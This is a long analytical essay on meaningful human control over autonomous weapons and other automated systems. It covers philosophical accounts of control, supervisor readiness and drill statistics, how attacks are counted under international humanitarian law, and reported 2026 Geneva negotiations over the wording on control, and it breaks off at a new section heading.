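Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which was meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck. Suppose someone watching a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal goes to make coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final between the same players. Federer later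 wins, so the belief is true. But the viewer would have believed it even if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's account they did not know it.

A weapon must track both the facts and what people have reason to do about them. It must register children at a target if and only if they are there. If the figures turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander's reasons would change, and the system's behaviour should change too. A good record does not show that a system tracks either facts or reasons. One image classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves gave correct answers until someone showed it a dog in the snow.

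Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. These may be designers' or legislators' reasons instead of the operator's. They suggest that a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society has set rather than one driver's eccentric reading of them. The reasons also don't have to be good. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, meets both conditions. The commander is guilty because the weapon does what the commander wanted.

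People can improve tracking by changing a system's surroundings as well as the system itself. A car that cannot drive safely around cyclists may still be under meaningful control if road planners give it a lane that cyclists cannot enter.

Tracing means that the outcome leads back to a person who understood the system and their own responsibility for it. In the standard example, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. If someone had secretly drugged the driver's tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

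For a machine, tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that deciding when to use it is the commander's job, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in this case, even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

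The case of an airline pilot shows how tracing can work when there is no time to think. Airlines expect pilots to defer to the collision avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though pilots can override it. Pilots therefore have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who fails to do this may be responsible for a collision that they could no longer prevent when it happened. If the pilot could not have discovered the fault, responsibility moves back to the people who designed or maintained the system. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible.

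A system could meet both the tracking and tracing conditions and run from start to finish without anyone intervening. Tracking depends on how the system would behave if the facts or the reasons were different, and tracing depends on what somebody understood. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Asaro, who wants a human decision close in time to each attack. They partly agree with Roorda, who argues that commanders can keep control by following NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks.

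But they doubt that procedures are enough. Before using an autonomous weapon, a general would have to assess its accuracy, whether it could obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and whether the staff could switch it off immediately. An official duty to assess these things does not give a general the ability to do so. In 2018, they also thought that existing weapons would fail the tracking condition in unstructured surroundings, where a system has to distinguish civilians who have taken up arms from those who have not.

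Without a supervisor, tracking becomes harder over time because people's reasons change after a system has started. If two governments agree a ceasefire while a weapon is searching for targets, its commander no longer has a reason to attack, but a weapon with no communication link cannot respond to the change. The risk is small over ten minutes but considerable over a month. People therefore need some way to tell a long-running system that their reasons have changed, even if they never do.

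### Readiness without design, and design without readiness

These theories support the conclusion that a person who is ready to intervene is in control. They also support a separate conclusion, that good design is enough for control even if nobody is standing by.

Frankfurt's driver supports only the conclusion about readiness. Suppose the driver sets the wheel straight, gets out and lets the car roll down a walled track, and it arrives safely. He planned well, but he could not have adjusted anything on the way, so on Frankfurt's account he was not guiding the car. Frankfurt wrote that guidance does not depend on what came before a movement, so designing the movement in advance does not count as guiding it.

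Adding self-correcting steering would not give a sleeping owner control of the car. Frankfurt distinguished movements that a person guides from purposeful movements that some other mechanism guides, and a car that steers itself downhill is moving in the second way. Anyone who thinks that good design alone is enough for control has to rely on Pettit's posts or on tracking and tracing.

In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Tim McFarland, a scholar of the law on autonomous weapons, points out that a computer controls an autonomous weapon by running software that people wrote. The software follows a process humans defined for deciding when to attack and how to respond to changes in the surroundings. So a commander who uses the weapon is choosing between a decision that someone makes "live" during the attack and a process that people specified earlier and the machine carries out,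 not between a human decision and a machine's. Sometimes the operator still picks individual targets, and sometimes the human decision is broader, more like a policy that the software applies to each target.

McFarland thinks control is meaningful if all the human and technical measures together ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. He does not conclude that every autonomous weapon meets this standard. Whether meeting it requires a human in or on the loop depends on the operation. He also suggests that people who object to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity should ask for human involvement as a separate requirement.

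The main objection is that a designer does not know the case at hand. A programmer who writes a rule for recognising military trucks has made no decision about the truck that villagers have just borrowed to take wounded people to hospital. A commenter on the ICRC post similarly asked whether a programmer's choice of software corresponds to the weapon's later assessment that a particular object is a military target.

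McFarland could answer that the designer and the commander may know enough between them, since the designer knows the machine and the commander knows the place and time. But tracing can fail when knowledge is divided this way. The answer works only if the commander understands the machine well enough to see which local facts will matter.

Systems that learn are harder to fit into McFarland's argument. Another reader asked how programmers could control what a weapon learned after they finished with it. McFarland replied that developers would have to limit what it could learn and verify those limits, but he left open whether lawyers would need to review each new behaviour or only the learning process. The problem is greater for the language-model agents that Davidovic describes. Engineers write the procedure that trains such an agent, but not the rules by which it interprets an order, so it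 is only loosely true that humans defined its decision process.

Designs also go out of date. Pettit considers a state run by a robot with no will of its own, designed to do everything its citizens might wish. He dismisses the idea partly because even an ideal design could not keep up with changes in technology, culture and people's sense of their own interests. This is a minor problem for a weapon that operates for an hour, but a major one for software that decides welfare claims for ten years.

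If all human-written software counted as human control, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. Article 36 made the same complaint in 2013 about the setting of parameters. Design-level control is a matter of degree, and it depends on how many of the possible cases the designers and the commander have in effect already decided. They have decided nearly all of them for a gun that shoots at rockets over an empty field, but far fewer for a weapon that searches a town, so the degree of control depends on the surroundings as much as on the software.

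### When is a supervisor really ready?

Frankfurt's driver is plausibly in control because he has everything he needs. He can see the road, he knows how to drive, his brakes work, and no passenger has forbidden him to use them. A supervisor of an autonomous system needs the equivalent:

- **Information**: signs that something is going wrong reach the supervisor.
- **Understanding**: the supervisor can tell what those signs mean and what the system is likely to do next.
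- **Authority**: the supervisor may stop or redirect the system, and the system obeys.
- **Time**: the supervisor can do all this before the damage is done.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, similarly describe human control as the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence an AI system. They stress that the choice has to take effect. If a doctor rejects an AI system's diagnosis but the software blocks the correction, the doctor has no real authority over the system.

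The condition about time can be written as an inequality:

**time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm**

Time to harm runs from the first sign that a system is going wrong until nobody can prevent the damage. Time to notice also starts at that first sign. Time to act includes any delay before the machine responds.

A benefits office might use software that suspends payments. Each suspension takes effect ten days after the software orders it, so the time to harm is 240 hours. One night a fault causes the software to order 400 suspensions instead of the usual 40. A supervisor sees the daily total within 24 hours, spends 48 hours examining files to find out what happened, and takes 2 hours to cancel the batch. This takes 74 hours in total, leaving 166 hours before the suspensions would have taken effect. The supervisor is ready to deal with this kind of fault, even in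 years when it never occurs.

Now suppose that only a director can cancel a batch, and that the director takes eight days to reply. This adds 192 hours, for a total of 266, and the payments stop before anyone can prevent it. The supervisor is just as attentive and the software is the same, but the intervention comes too late because the supervisor lacks the authority to cancel the batch.

The office passes the test only for faults the supervisor can see. If the software wrongly suspends one person's payment among the usual 40, the daily total looks normal. The supervisor has ten days to act but no reason to, so the office has no supervisory readiness for that claimant. To catch such errors, it would have to look at individual cases or give claimants a quick way to complain.

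A person who is supposed to take over a self-driving car in an emergency is not ready to intervene while reading a book. According to *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, some simulator experiments suggested that drivers may need up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the situation after reading or napping, while typical accidents leave only one or two seconds to react. The car must therefore make the decision itself, and any human control over those seconds has to come from the car's design.

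The same reader might pass the test for a different event. If the car gives a minute's warning before the end of the stretch of road it can handle, a driver who needs 40 seconds to become aware of the situation has 20 left to take the wheel. So it makes sense to call a supervisor ready only for particular faults, in a particular system, with a particular amount of warning.

A supervisor who responds fast enough on average may still sometimes be too slow to intervene. For example, a supervisor who has 30 seconds and needs 20 on average will fail one time in ten if they take 45 seconds that often. A supervisor can also lose the ability to intervene just when they need it, as when an enemy jams the radio link at the start of an attack.

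Training supervisors to react faster is one way to satisfy the inequality. Engineers can also extend the time to harm by slowing the machine down or delaying the moment when an action becomes irreversible, as the benefits office does. They can hardly do this for a gun that defends a base against rockets, because the rocket's flight time limits the time available. The half-second veto Singer described for the C-RAM would leave an operator almost no time to understand anything, so most of the control over that gun has to come from its design and the limits on its use.

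### What a clean record proves

Years without an accident are weak evidence that supervisors are ready to intervene, because they have no need to intervene when the system works properly. To learn whether supervisors can stop a failing system, an organisation has to introduce faults, preferably without warning, and count how often the supervisors act in time.

Even a perfect score in such drills proves less than people might expect. Let *p* be the proportion of faults that the supervisor would fail to stop in the long run. If the drills are independent, the probability of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

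(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30 clean drills, the upper bound on the supervisor's failure rate is still about 10%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean drills, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If a system goes wrong 50 times a year, a supervisor with 30 clean drills could still fail to stop it five times a year. The true rate may be much lower, but 30 drills are too few to establish that.

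The calculation also assumes that the drills resemble real faults. Ten drills of the same fault in one afternoon are not independent, and people who know that a drill is coming are more alert than usual. Such flaws can leave the real failure rate above the calculated bound.

The same formula applies to tests of the machine, where design-level control has a practical advantage. Engineers can run software through many thousands of simulated cases, while few organisations could drill a human crew 3,000 times. Engineers can therefore set a much tighter upper bound on the machine's failure rate, but only for situations like the ones they simulated. A hundred thousand successful runs over a simulated empty field provide little evidence about how the machine would perform over a town.

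### Command instead of control

Armed forces already depend on people who act out of their commander's sight. In mission command, which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander sets an operation's purpose, acceptable risk and desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating autonomous machines similarly in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that "meaningful human command" would suit more capable systems better.

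In mission command, a commander who gives an order also assigns roles, sets constraints, and monitors how the operation is going. Applied to machines, this approach would combine design-level control with supervisory readiness, and a person would judge the mission instead of each action.

But mission command relies on qualities that machines may lack. The commander and the subordinate have to trust each other and share an understanding of the problem, and the subordinate has to show disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of these principles. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, so the people above it have to bear more of the responsibility than they would for a soldier.

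United States policy has followed a similar approach since 2012, when the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials avoided the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input.

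At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, an American delegation argued that an operator could control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise little judgment if they only pressed a button by reflex to approve its recommendations. Supporters of a judgment on each decision would agree. But the delegation added that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation", which is close to McFarland's position.

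Most of the safeguards that Firlej and Taeihagh describe in the 2012 text apply before anyone uses the weapon. The department must verify the hardware and software, test the weapon under realistic conditions and establish training and procedures. In the field, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with the operator's intentions should either stop or seek further human input. This safeguard helps only when the weapon can detect that it has departed from those intentions, and a weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier may not detect the error.

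The department revised the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. The revised text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and Hepworth and colleagues call this the most commonly cited definition. The directive sets no minimum level of judgment for all weapons, so the department can require approval for every shot from one weapon and for no shots from another. A dispute over whether a supplier could impose its own limits arose in 2026, when the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that its Claude models would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

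## What counts as one decision?

A rule that a person must judge each decision has no definite meaning until someone defines what counts as one decision. The automation scale for undersea vehicles had the same problem, because a machine's level depended on what the user counted as a step.

In an invented case, a commander wants to destroy rocket launchers that are shelling a town. She has a drone that carries five small missiles and can loiter, circling over an area until its sensors find a target. She releases it over farmland measuring four kilometres by three, for 30 minutes, with permission for up to five strikes on one class of vehicle, an eight-wheeled rocket launcher. Nobody approves the individual strikes. The drone finds five launchers and fires at each. Every launcher has a crew of three, and two farm workers are standing close enough to the last one to be in danger.

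The commander released the drone once, it struck five times, and it put 17 people at risk. This could count as one decision, five, or 17.

| Unit of decision | Number | What per-decision judgment would require | Does the release order satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 | A person considers the whole flight before it starts | Yes, if the commander really considered it |
| Strike | 5 | A person considers each launcher and its surroundings before the drone fires | No |
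| Person at risk | 17 | A person considers each soldier and each farm worker | No |

Adding an operator who approves every strike would provide a judgment on each strike, but probably not on each person killed. The operator would see a launcher on a screen and might never see the three soldiers in it. Most artillery fire would also fail a test that required a judgment on each person, so few supporters of per-decision judgment can want to count decisions this way. Yet the strictest form of the dignity argument seems to require counting by person, because the objection is that nobody considered the human being who died.

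The other arguments for human judgment lead to different counts of decisions. Someone worried about unforeseen facts wants a person to look at the fifth launcher, who might notice the farm workers. Someone concerned with responsibility may want only the commander's judgment, because the commander can answer for the whole flight from the moment of release. So people who all ask for "a judgment on each decision" can disagree about whether this flight needs one judgment, five or 17.

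Counting by release has an obvious weakness. If the commander had sent the drone over a whole province for a month, with a fresh load of missiles every day, she would still have made one decision. Any weapon that a human switches on would then satisfy per-decision judgment. The release is a plausible unit only if something keeps it small. (The same difficulty arises when one instruction sets a software agent off on hundreds of steps.)

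### What the law means by an attack

Lawyers might count each attack as one decision, since most IHL rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to "attacks". Article 49 of the first Additional Protocol defines these as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* accepts that this definition is clear and concise but argues that it would be a mistake to stop there. Firing a missile at a rocket launcher is plainly an act of violence, but the definition doesn't settle whether firing five missiles in half an hour is five attacks or one.

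International judgments collected by the Case Matrix Network cite the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which treats an attack as a specific military operation limited in time and place. The Yugoslavia tribunal also described an attack as a course of conduct involving acts of violence. Under either description, one attack could include several shots. But the judges were trying criminal cases and did not have to decide how often a human must stop and think.

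The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik finds no consensus on what counts as one attack by an autonomous weapon. According to the summary of his work in the Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests*, the possible definitions range from a single shot, through a series of shots at the same target, to a campaign against many objectives that share a "signature", the pattern by which sensors recognise them. Kwik would set the scope by how close together the events are in time and space. On that approach, hitting five launchers parked in one field within a minute would look more like a single attack than hitting five launchers scattered across the farmland over the course of half an hour.

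The ICRC counts one attack each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a particular person or object, even if the weapon fires several times at once. But it holds that every one of these attacks begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessments, and that no human is involved in selecting or engaging targets after activation. It finds a precedent in the law on mines, where several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

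So in the example, the commander launches five attacks at once. Before launching, she must be satisfied that every strike the drone might make will be lawful, wherever in the area and whenever in the 30 minutes it happens. A large number of attacks does not by itself mean that a human has made many separate judgments.

The campaign group Article 36 (2015) took a different view in remarks to states, insisting that an attack, even one with several targets, must have bounds in time and space. A year later it called the attack a unit of "legal management", and it shares Roff's rule that each new attack needs a new human judgment. The commander's order may therefore cover all five launchers if they belong to one attack; otherwise, the drone has to wait for her next judgment after attacking the first.

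Much therefore depends on how broadly "an attack" is defined, and the group Article 36 expects autonomy in weapons to broaden the definition. Armies plan at several levels, from local tactical actions to broad strategy. If lawyers assessed only the broad level, they could approve a large operation on its overall results even though some of the actions within it were unlawful. The group adds that this would also undermine states' legal reviews of new weapons, because reviewers would be testing a weapon against a concept that the weapon was helping to broaden.

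A related dispute concerns proportionality. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states hold that civilian harm should be weighed against the military advantage of the attack as a whole. Heyns made a similar concession. Suppose that destroying the fifth launcher would add little, because four are already burning, and that the strike would probably kill the two farm workers. The strike may be excessive if it is judged alone, but the two deaths may look acceptable when weighed against the destruction of an entire rocket battery.

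The ICRC allows this kind of pooling only if the attack as a whole is a finite event and the strikes belong together, for instance because they are all meant to destroy a single composite objective. Its example is a group of loitering weapons sent against the radars of one air-defence system. Five launchers from one battery might also qualify, but if the launchers merely happened to be driving through the same farmland, the commander would have to justify each strike separately.

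None of these readings follows from the text alone. Tim McFarland, who described the commander's choice as one between a live decision and a process specified earlier, points out in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that IHL contains very little about how people must control their weapons. Lawyers have to infer the limits on autonomy from general rules based on the assumption that people will fill roles which a machine may now partly take over.

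### What Article 57 asks

Article 57 of the Protocol lists the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. Quéguiner, in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, treats it as the main source of these duties because the treaties on particular weapons only apply the same duties to specific means of warfare.

Some of the duties come before the attack. The commander and her planners must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the harm they expect would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also warn civilians of an attack that may affect them, unless circumstances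 do not permit.

After the release, those responsible must still do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The ICRC infers from this that instructions given in advance are not enough by themselves.

Article 57 opens by requiring that in military operations, "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population". This duty covers operations, a wider term than attacks, so it lasts for the whole 30 minutes whether lawyers count one attack or five.

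It is harder to say what constant care requires when nobody is watching the drone. McFarland's position suggests that the commander could take this care beforehand, through the limits she sets. The ICRC argues that designers should also let users monitor an autonomous weapon and switch it off in time, and that a weapon without this feature needs a way to destroy or disable itself. It rejects the excuse that a weapon was too fast for anyone to intervene. If the commander could feasibly have used a slower drone with a video link, and this would have reduced the danger to the farm workers, the rules may have required her to use it.

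This reading of Article 57 gives considerable support to supervisory readiness. It gives less support to requiring fresh approval before each strike, because a duty to cancel a strike when a problem becomes apparent is a duty to be able to stop it.

### The wider loop

In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on international law, defended something close to counting by release. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, separates a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and engages a particular target, from a wider loop that covers the whole targeting process. In the wider loop people set objectives, choose targets and weapons, plan the mission and consider the consequences for civilians. An autonomous weapon removes people from the narrow loop only. They make the final decision to use force earlier, when they decide to deploy and activate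 the weapon.

The report's real-life case, the Israeli Harpy, resembles the invented one. The Harpy flies a search pattern over a designated area for a set time and attacks enemy radars that meet certain criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will attack but not which radar. The Dutch advisers regard the limits on target type, time and area as human decisions. They considered Article 36's focus on individual attacks but preferred to judge human control over the entire targeting process.

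There was precedent for part of their view. People have fired weapons without a live view of the target since the catapult, and a pilot who shoots at an enemy aircraft often sees it only on instruments. The advisers also did not think the earlier decision was easy. A commander has to know how likely the sensors are to misread a signal and whether the settings leave room for false targets. The longer the gap between activation and strike, the more restraint she must show, and she cannot claim afterwards that the result was unforeseeable. If she uses the weapon in a kind of situation it was not developed for, she may be criminally reckless.

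Merel Ekelhof reaches a similar view by examining targeting in practice, based on interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. Ekelhof describes an F-16 fighter pilot who has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Other people have already identified the compound, checked that it is a lawful target, estimated the harm to civilians and chosen bombs that steer themselves to a set of coordinates by GPS. The pilot flies within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot doesn't see the compound, gather intelligence about it or perform any legal analysis.

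There is very little meaningful human control in the cockpit of a crewed aircraft on an ordinary mission. Ekelhof calls this distributed control, and thinks the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions.

Her case is good evidence that the judgment need not come from the person who pulls the trigger. It is weaker evidence for the loitering drone, because in her case analysts looked at the compound and a commander approved it by its coordinates. In the drone example, the commander chose only a class of vehicle and an area of land, and nobody chose the fifth launcher before or during the flight. Distributed control can move the judgment about a particular target to someone else in the organisation, but someone still has to make it.

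In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini make this point against the Dutch approach, and cite Ekelhof's work alongside it. They accept that planners can control attacks on targets they know about in advance and can locate with reasonable certainty, but find the wider loop largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity, which turn up during the mission. They argue that after release the weapon acts without human restraint, and the state owes civilians a duty of care that none of its people can perform. Loitering makes this worse because the conditions that justified the release may change while the weapon is circling.

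"Without restraint" is too strong for a drone that can fire only at launchers, over 12 square kilometres, for half an hour. But the criticism is right about new facts, and the Dutch advisers can hardly deny it, since they define an autonomous weapon as one whose attack people cannot stop once they have launched it. Their view also depends on target criteria that people fixed beforehand. They acknowledged that a weapon that adapted to its surroundings and attacked targets nobody had anticipated would leave humans outside even the wider loop, but they thought such weapons unlikely for decades. The language-model agents that Davidovic describes have brought such weapons much closer.

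### How limits carry a judgment forward

If an operator had to approve each of the five strikes, she would have to ask every time whether the target is a military objective, who is near it, and whether destroying it is still worth the harm. The commander can answer these questions once, before the release, if she has good reason to think the answers will be the same at each strike, and the limits she sets give her that reason.

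A rough calculation shows how they work. Suppose the commander has checked every vehicle in the area at the moment of release, so that mistakes can come only from civilian vehicles that drive in later. Then

**expected wrong matches = *r* × *t* × *m***

where *r* is the number of civilian vehicles entering per hour, *t* is the length of the flight in hours, and *m* is the share of those vehicles that the drone's sensors would take for a target. Say that 20 vehicles enter per hour and that one in 1,000 would pass for an eight-wheeled launcher. In half an hour the expected number of wrong matches is 20 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.01, or about one in every 100 flights.

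A flight of ten hours raises the expected number of wrong matches to 0.2, or about one for every five flights. If the commander keeps the flight to half an hour but changes the target to lorries carrying soldiers, and one civilian vehicle in ten looks like such a lorry, she should expect one wrong match per flight. A larger area includes more roads, which raises *r*. The limit of five strikes restricts how many vehicles the drone can hit before a person has to judge the situation again, but it does not appear in the formula and does nothing to prevent the first mistake.

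The choice of target also matters legally. A rocket launcher is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, so its status will hardly change in 30 minutes. A requisitioned lorry is a military objective only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC says a merchant ship is unlikely to set off a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of enemy submarine, but a weapon that seeks out repurposed utility trucks may strike similar trucks used by fleeing civilians. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objectives by nature and to places without civilians. The second restriction would prevent the commander from releasing her drone over farmland where people were working. States argued over such limits in 2026.

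How large an area or how long a flight is too much depends on the surroundings. Article 36 holds that a larger area and a longer flight always mean less control when environments are equally complex, but that a commander may understand a wide stretch of sea better than a small patch of land. A fixed maximum for all weapons, such as one hour of flight, would therefore be too strict in some places and too lax in others.

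Limits do not solve the problem for someone who counts one decision per person at risk. They let one judgment stand in for five by keeping the relevant facts the same, which is enough if the purpose of judging is to get the facts right. But if the purpose is for somebody to consider each person before a machine kills them, the commander has not done so, however small the area, because she never knew who would be in the launchers.

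### When the facts change

An earlier judgment stops covering later strikes when a fact it relied on is no longer true. The ICRC expects commanders to allow for every relevant change that they could reasonably foresee. If farm workers return to the fields at 2:00 and the commander releases the drone at 1:45, her judgment that the fields are empty holds for 15 minutes, so she should set the drone's time limit to match, even though it can fly for longer.

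Other changes are bad luck. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares the case to that of an archer, whose control over an arrow depends partly on the wind and how long the arrow is in the air. If a child walks into a targeted building after launch, people have traditionally regarded the death as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did their best with what they knew. That excuse is convincing for an arrow or a shell, but less so for a drone that circles for half an hour, because the commander chose the long interval and may have been able to choose a drone she could recall.

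Devitt also asks whether a projectile should abort by itself when it detects the child, and thinks preventing the harm seems just. A drone that held its fire whenever it detected people on foot near a launcher would have spared the two farm workers. This would be design-level control, possibly very good, but nobody would have judged the fifth strike.

The strikes also change the situation. After the first explosion, crews may abandon their launchers or try to surrender, and families may flee along the roads. By the third strike, the battery may have stopped firing on the town, so each further strike gains less while the danger to civilians is the same or greater. The fifth strike therefore relies on the oldest information, and the previous four have changed the situation since that information was gathered. This is a reason to permit fewer strikes per release, or to make the drone pause between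 them.

A pause need not mean starting the deliberation again. For targets that planners have already chosen, Amoroso and Tamburrini would have an operator approve the strike after confirming that nothing has happened to make it unlawful. Their default for targets of opportunity is stricter and would require a person to choose each one. The commander could use the lighter check for her launchers by having an operator look at the surroundings of each one before the drone fires. The check would take seconds, and in the example it might well have saved the farm workers. But it needs a working radio link, so the commander has to decide before the release whether the drone fires anyway or flies home if the enemy jams the link.

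## What did states agree about control of autonomous weapons in 2026?

In 2026 governments argued over whether a commander must still be able to stop or redirect an autonomous weapon after releasing it. The debate took place in a group of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention has 128 parties, and the group decides by consensus, so any government can block a proposal. The group's task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty.

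The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a draft that he revised between rounds of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), his version of 18 December 2025, makes compliance with international law depend on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists five measures by which states should ensure this:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and people give due regard to ethics.
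- Make sure that its users can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

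None of these measures would require a person to approve each strike. The draft defines a LAWS as a system that identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, so requiring approval for each strike would in effect ban all LAWS. Most of the measures are design-level controls. Only the deactivation measure clearly concerns supervisory readiness, and because it says "and/or", a state could satisfy it with a self-destruct timer and no one supervising the weapon.

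Delegates had already debated what the phrase meant in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). In the July 2026 draft, the chair left out "context-appropriate" and clarified that human judgment and control need not mean constant direct control. Belgium pointed out that even "human judgment and control" was a compromise for governments that had first asked for meaningful human control.

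The best evidence for the final week of talks, from 31 August to 4 September, is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of transcripts made by speech-recognition software. They are not official records, and they contain mistakes. LAWS appears as "laws", and in a transcript from the following week "control and human judgment" becomes "controlling human judgment". Paragraph numbers are also unreliable, because they changed as the chair added and cut text. The list of measures was in paragraph 36 of the July draft, paragraph 38 of the text discussed on Tuesday and paragraph 37 on Thursday. By Friday evening, at least part of it was back in paragraph 36.

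### Why the order of the words changed

For the final week, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". In the new phrase, "human" no longer describes "control", which leaves room for forms of control that no person exercises while the weapon is running.

Israel had objected that some readers would take the old phrase, "human judgment and control", presented as a single concept, to mean ongoing human control over the system's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgment by designing the system, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and deciding to activate the system. The United Kingdom also supported the change. It described human mechanisms of control as part of a wider set, some of which apply to equipment, and thought the essential thing was that human judgment should implement the law.

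Pakistan replied that people carry out every measure on the list. They set the boundaries of the area, limit the duration, choose the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Pakistan added that if the text said "control" without "human", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Sri Lanka feared that the new order would reduce the human role to administrative oversight of a system. It added that war crimes depend on a person's intent and knowledge, so it would become harder to hold a commander responsible when an algorithm failed.

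Some delegations also cared whether "judgment" or "control" came first. The African group had argued that judgment precedes control and informs it. Japan agreed but still supported putting "control" first, so the order probably mattered less than the sentence that followed. In the chair's proposal, that sentence had human beings exercising control "directly or indirectly", and Greece was satisfied with this wording. Norway was very sceptical of the new order but prepared to accept it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the substance of human control.

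### Keeping the capacity to intervene

Under the chair's new sentence, humans could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL.

Norway took this to mean that a determination made before activation is always enough. It accepted that this is sometimes true, but said that the duty of constant care can require people to reassess an attack when circumstances change, which the sentence did not allow for. Pakistan objected to the word "provided" because a state could decide in good faith that a weapon would comply, and so satisfy the paragraph, even if it could not constrain what the weapon did next. Ecuador also said that a prior human evaluation was not enough by itself.

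Ireland had proposed different wording, which Pakistan, Panama and Colombia supported. Under this wording, control did not have to be constant or direct, but people had to judge whether the use of the weapon was lawful and "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the operation. Norway wanted to add that this includes cases in which changing circumstances call for a reassessment.

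Suppose the commander sends a drone over farmland to destroy rocket launchers, and ten minutes into the flight the two governments agree a ceasefire. Under the chair's wording, her judgment before release could be enough, but under Ireland's or Norway's she would need some way to tell the drone to stop. If nothing had changed since release, none of these wordings would require her to approve any of the strikes.

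Singapore doubted that Ireland's wording was feasible. It took "throughout the operation" to imply constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, where a human would probably have neither the cognitive ability nor the capacity to intervene meaningfully.

Norway answered that its text did not demand constant control. Under the text, if the law requires a person to make a judgment at some point, the person must be able to apply that judgment to the system at that point. This answer works well for a gun defending an isolated base, where only rockets are likely to appear and the commander's earlier judgment still holds. It works less well for a gun near an airport, where a new judgment might be needed within seconds and nobody could make it in time. Norway's wording would then seem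 to require tighter limits on the gun, or keeping it switched off when airliners are nearby. Singapore's objection shows that such restrictions could have serious drawbacks, though people would also most want the safeguard near an airport.

Finland also noted that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack. An autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence might still abort the attack after that point, so Finland preferred to delete "throughout the operation of the system". This is an argument for relying on the weapon's design, instead of an operator who is ready to intervene, in the last moments before a strike. Such control works only for problems that the designers foresaw and the sensors can detect, which would not include a ceasefire.

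### Does each use need a human determination?

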